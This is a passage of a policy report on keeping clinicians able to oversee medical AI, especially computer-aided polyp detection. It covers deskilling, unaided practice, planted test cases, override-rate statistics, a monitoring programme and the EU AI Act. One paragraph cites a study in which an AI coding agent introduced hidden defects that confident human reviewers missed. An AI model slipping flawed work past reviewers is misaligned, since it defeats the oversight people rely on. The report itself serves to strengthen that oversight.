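| Clearing low-risk mammograms | AI alone is plausible but not yet established | Detection holds up in a trial, but evidence on interval cancers is needed |
| Diagnosing a patient with unexplained symptoms | The duties are too weak, and AI alone is premature | Review has not reliably improved on AI, but the evidence comes mainly from written cases |

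The critics' case is strongest in colonoscopy. A hospital can't hand the search entirely to the software, because a doctor has to steer the endoscope and expose the bowel wall, and the software can mark only what the camera captures. Since the doctor will be there anyway, maintaining the doctor's ability to search takes fewer extra resources than in mammography, where the purpose of using AI alone is to avoid needing a person to examine the images.

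A rule that lets physicians overturn an AI's open-ended diagnosis without giving a reason could quickly become hard to defend if AI does as well with real patients as it has with written cases. A useful hospital trial would compare AI alone, physicians alone and physicians who review the AI's diagnosis. It would count both the errors that reviewers catch and the correct diagnoses they overturn.

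## Ways to keep overseers able to oversee

A colonoscopy needs a doctor however good computer-aided detection (CADe) software becomes, so hospitals have good reason to keep that doctor able to find polyps the software misses. The right measure depends on what has gone wrong. Practice without the software may restore a faded skill, but it may not stop a skilled doctor from assuming that an unmarked screen shows no polyps, and a trainee who never learned to find polyps has no skill to restore. Few researchers have tested such measures on clinicians, so much of the evidence comes from airports, cockpits and laboratory tasks.

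### Scheduled work without AI

The simplest remedy for lost skill is to switch the software off for some sessions. Ong, Merle and colleagues (2026), in *Flight rules for clinical AI*, suggest a minimum amount of unaided practice for clinicians who routinely use AI. Hospitals could set quotas of cases without AI and use the results as a baseline for noticing when the clinician or the system gets worse.

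Practising without the software is a sound idea, but nobody knows how much practice is enough. The Polish endoscopists' unassisted detection fell even though they did nearly half of their later colonoscopies without the software. The Japanese doctors also worked both with and without it, and their performance did not decline. If the Polish fall came from habit or reduced effort, more unassisted sessions might not have helped.

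Unaided practice also gives doctors little feedback on what they miss. The main cost is whatever the software would have found in those patients.

### Judgement before output

Clinicians could also record their own judgement before they see the AI's. This mainly addresses automation bias, but it also keeps clinicians in practice, because they do the whole task themselves. A radiologist could rate a mammogram before the AI's marks appear. An endoscopist could inspect one stretch of bowel with the marks off, then switch them on and look again, which would also provide the missing feedback on how well the endoscopist inspects without the AI.

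The 2025 *New England Journal of Medicine* article on supervising trainees applies the same principle. Abdulnour and colleagues cite a study in which more than a third of advanced medical students missed a language model's wrong answers. Ochsner's *Teaching Medicine in the Age of AI* sets out their teaching routine, DEFT-AI. The supervisor first asks for the trainee's own reasoning and separates it from the AI's output. The trainee then gives evidence for and against the diagnosis and considers where the two lines of reasoning diverged and which was right. Finally, the supervisor teaches the relevant skill and advises on how to use AI.

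The evidence for having clinicians decide before they see the AI's output is mixed. Some research supports it, but the physicians in Everett and colleagues' trial benefited from AI in either order. Recording clinicians' first judgements, which they remain free to change, lets a hospital count how often they abandon a right answer for a wrong one. Without that record, the hospital could not detect these changes.

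Having overseers check every output takes time and may hurt morale. In the workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, experts overseeing an AI that graded student tests often checked every test, and found this ineffective and frustrating. Milder approaches include having the system reveal information in stages or offer several possible outputs instead of one. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) includes both in the questions for developers that it derives from Article 14.

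### Known test cases in routine work

*Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* explains that searchers miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare (in 2% of images rather than 50%), partly because they look at fewer objects.

Many airports respond by inserting fake threats. Their software projects a stored picture of a gun or bomb onto the X-ray image of a real bag and afterwards shows the screener that it was a test. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* notes that this makes targets more frequent and gives screeners feedback they would otherwise hardly ever receive. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports that screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard have to take remedial training.

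Becker and colleagues tested whether such cases also improve detection of real targets. In one of their four experiments, 81 students searched for a T or an O among similar letters. One of the two letters made up 80% of the inserted targets. Detection of that letter in the real trials rose from 70.5% to 78.9%, while detection of the other rose only from 66.9% to 69.9%, an increase that could be due to chance. False alarms stayed below 2%.

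For CADe, this suggests that test cases should resemble the lesions the software misses. A library of obvious polyps might do little to help endoscopists find flat adenomas. But the students were searching for letters, and airports' performance data are classified, so the size of any benefit in medicine is uncertain.

Test cases would be easiest to insert into a radiologist's list of scans. A fake adenoma in live colonoscopy video could lead a doctor to cut healthy tissue, so endoscopists would need to be tested on recorded clips between patients. Radiologists would have 20% more scans to read at the ratio used in Becker and colleagues' first experiment, one test case for every five real ones.

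### Regular tests and simulated failures

Periodic tests of unassisted performance can reveal deskilling, although they do not prevent it. Britain's diabetic retinopathy screening programme already does something similar by regularly measuring how accurately its human graders read images. Ong and colleagues point out that such measurement is rare elsewhere once doctors have passed their specialty exams. Tests take staff time, need hundreds of cases to detect a modest decline, and may overstate doctors' usual performance if they try harder than they do at work.

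Simulation lets people practise handling AI failures without endangering patients. Ong and colleagues want clinicians to rehearse cases in which the AI is wrong and then discuss when they should have trusted or overruled it. Some eye surgeons already run drills for a rare complication of cataract surgery. Ong and colleagues also suggest "surprise breaks" from AI, which could show whether a clinician is ready to work without it.

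Simulations need to include varied kinds of failure. Practice with puzzling instruments did not seem to help the Boeing 747 pilots, perhaps because it covered too few kinds. A CADe simulation that always hid the same sort of polyp could have the same weakness.

### Delaying AI in training

To prevent never-skilling, a training programme can withhold AI until a trainee shows basic competence. *Training future endoscopists* recommends setting clear benchmarks for finding polyps unaided, practising with CADe in simulation before using it on patients, and then gradually increasing exposure to it. One reason for caution is the suggestion, reported by Cottingham, that trainees who get answers from AI may not develop their own reasoning or learn when to check an output.

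Lei, Marlicz and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding artificial intelligence literacy in endoscopy training*, would rather teach trainees to work with AI than withhold it. They compare AI to scope guides, which are displays that help doctors follow the endoscope's position. Trainees learn to combine the display with what they see and feel, and can adapt when it is absent. Lei and colleagues also cite favourable results from Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*. That study compared only six endoscopists, so individual differences could easily explain the results.

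Delay also has a downside for patients, because inexperienced doctors may gain the most from the software, as they did in the Norwegian trial. A benchmark is therefore better than a fixed waiting period, which would make quick learners wait too long and give slow learners access too soon. Close supervision could protect patients in the meantime.

### Why a low override rate proves nothing

Hospitals can cheaply count how often clinicians overrule a system, and Ong and colleagues suggest monitoring how often the two agree as a check for over-reliance. But the override rate mixes several quantities:

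> override rate = system's error rate × share of errors caught + system's accuracy × share of right outputs overruled

An override rate alone doesn't show how well a reviewer catches errors. Suppose 20 of a system's 1,000 outputs are wrong. One reviewer catches 18 of the errors and overrules 2 correct outputs, while another catches 2 errors and overrules 18 correct outputs. Both have an override rate of 2%, but the first improves the results and the second makes them worse. A rate of 0.5% could come from a reviewer who misses most errors, or from an excellent reviewer of a system that makes only five errors in 1,000 outputs.

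Reviewers' confidence is not enough to show that their oversight works. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes introduced hidden defects. Participants were often highly confident when they missed a defect, and some saw evidence of one but misread it.

Looking for errors that the reviewer missed is more informative. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies track defects in samples of AI-generated work, including how serious each defect is and whether people found it during review or only later. A hospital could do the same by having experts re-examine a random sample of recordings. Inserting test cases also helps, because the hospital knows how many errors they contain.

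### What professional bodies and hospitals are doing

The most relevant professional guidance is the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy's *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy*, published by Mori, Kopylov and colleagues in December 2025. At least 90% of voters supported each of its six statements. Under the curriculum, doctors who use AI need basic competence in standard endoscopy and a basic understanding of AI, and the profession should develop practical training with approved systems. Doctors should also know about biases such as automation bias, and learn not to rely exclusively on AI for clinical decisions.

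Under the sixth statement, which matters most for deskilling, hospitals should monitor measures such as the adenoma detection rate (ADR) before, during and after they introduce AI. Mori and colleagues add that a period without the software may be necessary to see its effect on doctors, and that hospitals may consider withdrawing it if it does harm. They do not specify how many procedures to monitor or how large a fall should prompt action. They also make no recommendation on when trainees should start using AI, because the evidence is too limited. The statements rest on expert opinion, and the society says that they do not set a legal standard of care.

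The American Hospital Association's *How to Safely Use AI for Diagnosis* (2026) reports that ECRI, an American patient-safety organisation, named AI diagnosis its top safety concern for 2026 and warned against replacing clinical judgement. In August, the American Medical Association and the Digital Medicine Society published a framework that makes physicians responsible for exercising clinical judgement but does not aim "to preserve every task physicians perform today", according to TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress*.

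Some hospitals are taking precautions too. *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine* (Dyrda, 2026) reports that Banner Health scrutinises every AI tool before trainees can use it. Becker's Hospital Review's *Ohio health system spreads AI literacy to physicians* reports that Premier Health is teaching physicians how algorithms learn and when they may fail. These steps are sensible, but neither shows how well a doctor works without AI. Tanner reports that Eric Poon at Duke Health was still asking in November which skills clinicians need to retain.

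### Flying by hand

Aviation has dealt with this problem for decades. Ong and colleagues, whose team includes flight-safety specialists from Lufthansa, report that airlines encourage pilots to fly by hand on routine flights when the weather is good or the workload low, while simulator training is compulsory. The EU requires 48 hours of it every three years, though details vary between jurisdictions. Pilots also learn that if they stop understanding what the automation is doing, they should reduce it step by step or disconnect it until they understand the situation again.

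Encouraging manual practice may not achieve much, since few of the 747 pilots practised with all the relevant automation off. A few minutes of steering by hand might also do little for their weakest skills, which were cognitive.

The analogy between aviation and medicine is imperfect in several ways. A pilot who flies by hand on a clear day can see a mistake developing, has a colleague watching, and can usually correct it before anyone is harmed. An endoscopist who misses an adenoma may not find out for years. Patients also vary much more than aircraft of the same type. A flight simulator reproduces most of a pilot's job, but practising on recorded colonoscopies leaves out steering the endoscope. Automatic landing systems have certified limits, such as a maximum crosswind, beyond which pilots may not use them, whereas CADe gives no warning when it cannot recognise a lesion.

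Medicine can therefore borrow compulsory simulation more easily than unaided practice on real passengers.

### The patient examined without AI

If the software helps find adenomas, a patient examined without it may receive worse care so that the doctor can maintain their skills. In the earlier example with 1,000 lesions, if unaided practice prevented all loss of skill, doctors using the software would miss 20 lesions instead of 37, or 17 fewer. Without the software they would miss 200, or 180 more than with it. Patients as a group would be worse off if doctors did more than about 9% of procedures unaided.

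The objection gets stronger as AI improves. According to TechTarget, a *JAMA* viewpoint predicts that AI alone will outperform both physicians and physicians working with AI on cognitive medical tasks. Some of its authors are investors or executives in the field. If the prediction is right, preserving physicians' skill on those tasks would harm patients more and protect them less.

The benefit of CADe is less certain than the example assumes. Mori and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of non-randomised studies from ordinary practice in which the software did not improve detection, and the experienced Norwegian doctors did no better with it. For doctors like these, switching it off may do patients little harm. Hospitals also let trainees treat patients so that future patients will have competent doctors. They protect patients by supervising the trainees, and they should similarly protect patients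 in unaided sessions by telling them beforehand and letting them decline.

The best way to give doctors practice without depriving patients of the software's help is for doctors to search first without its marks, then look again with them. This makes the procedure longer, but avoids the risk of missing an adenoma because the software was withheld. However, doctors who know that the marks are coming may search less carefully the first time.

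### A monitoring programme for CADe

The hospital with eight endoscopists could run such a programme. Suppose each does 250 colonoscopies a year, or 2,000 in total. The baseline is the share of patients in whom they find at least one adenoma in the year before the software arrives, say 28%. The hospital also records patients' age, sex and reason for examination, and how long each doctor spends inspecting the bowel.

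After the software arrives, the hospital picks one session in four at random, which gives about 500 monitored procedures a year. In these, the doctor inspects each stretch of bowel with the marks off and notes any polyps, then switches the marks on for a second look. Only adenomas noted before the marks appear count towards the unassisted ADR. If the second look takes five minutes, the programme adds about 42 hours of procedure time a year.

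How many procedures would reveal a fall from 28% to 22%, roughly the one in Poland? With equal numbers before and after, the usual formula for an 80% chance of detecting the fall at the 5% significance level is:

> number in each period = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.28 × 0.72 + 0.22 × 0.78) ÷ (0.28 − 0.22)² ≈ 813

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the 80% chance of detection. The hospital's larger baseline of 2,000 reduces the number needed afterwards to about 500, or one year of monitoring. Treating the 28% as exact would reduce it to about 420, but the baseline is itself partly due to chance.

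The hospital then needs a threshold for action. If it waited for a statistically significant fall, it would act when the unassisted ADR dropped below about 23.6%. A threshold of 25% seems better because it would detect a true fall to 22% about 92% of the time. If nothing had changed, the ADR would still drop below 25% by chance about 9% of the time, but a false alarm would lead only to an investigation.

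That investigation should start with any changes in the patients or the inspection times, because either could explain a fall in the ADR. The hospital could then test the doctors on recorded clips to distinguish lost skill from low effort, and arrange practice with feedback for those who need it. If the ADR stayed low, the hospital could consider withdrawing the software, as Mori and colleagues suggest.

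These figures can be used only to judge the group, not individual doctors. Each doctor would do about 62 monitored procedures a year, so one whose true rate was still 28% could easily score from 17% to 39%. Collecting 813 procedures from one doctor would take 13 years. The hospital must also keep each doctor's share of the procedures steady, because a change in who did the work could move the average without any change in skill. Among the experienced doctors in the trial by Pedersen and colleagues, initial detection rates ranged from 11.6% to 37.3%.

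If the software logs its marks without showing them on screen, the hospital can also estimate how many adenomas both the doctor and the software missed. Suppose they find 120 of the same adenomas, the doctor finds 20 that the software misses, and the software finds 40 that the doctor misses. If their misses are independent, both missed about 7 more (20 × 40 ÷ 120). The doctor would then have caught 20 of the software's 27 misses. The true catch rate is probably lower, because some adenomas are hard for both to find.

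### What regulators could require

Once the AI Act's duties for devices begin in August 2028, regulators could require some of these measures without new legislation, if medical devices stay under the Act's main high-risk rules.

| Measure | Under existing provisions | What would need new law |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding and revealing marks | Article 14 supports a control that lets the doctor do this | A duty on every doctor to search first without marks |
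| Planted errors and simulation | A notified body could ask the manufacturer for evidence that overseers catch errors | Compulsory simulator hours for overseers |
| Scheduled work without AI | Hospitals must arrange it if the manufacturer's instructions require it | A minimum quota for all hospitals |
| Tests of unassisted performance | An authority could ask how a hospital knows that its overseers are competent | A set test, interval or pass mark |
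| Monitoring | Hospitals must monitor the system and keep its logs | A duty to measure and report unassisted detection |

Delayed access for trainees fits better in national training requirements, which can already set the skills a doctor must show before moving on.

Much could therefore depend on manufacturers' instructions. If further studies confirm the Polish result, authorities could use device law's rules on monitoring products after sale to press manufacturers to include regular unassisted checks in their instructions. The Commission's planned guidelines could also recommend such checks as evidence of competence, but could not require them.

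Requiring a fixed quota of unaided work would be premature, because nobody knows how much practice is enough and the harm to patients could outweigh the benefit. A duty to measure unassisted performance is easier to justify. If Parliament and the Council add new oversight rules for health institutions when they reform device law, they could include this duty and let each hospital choose its remedy.
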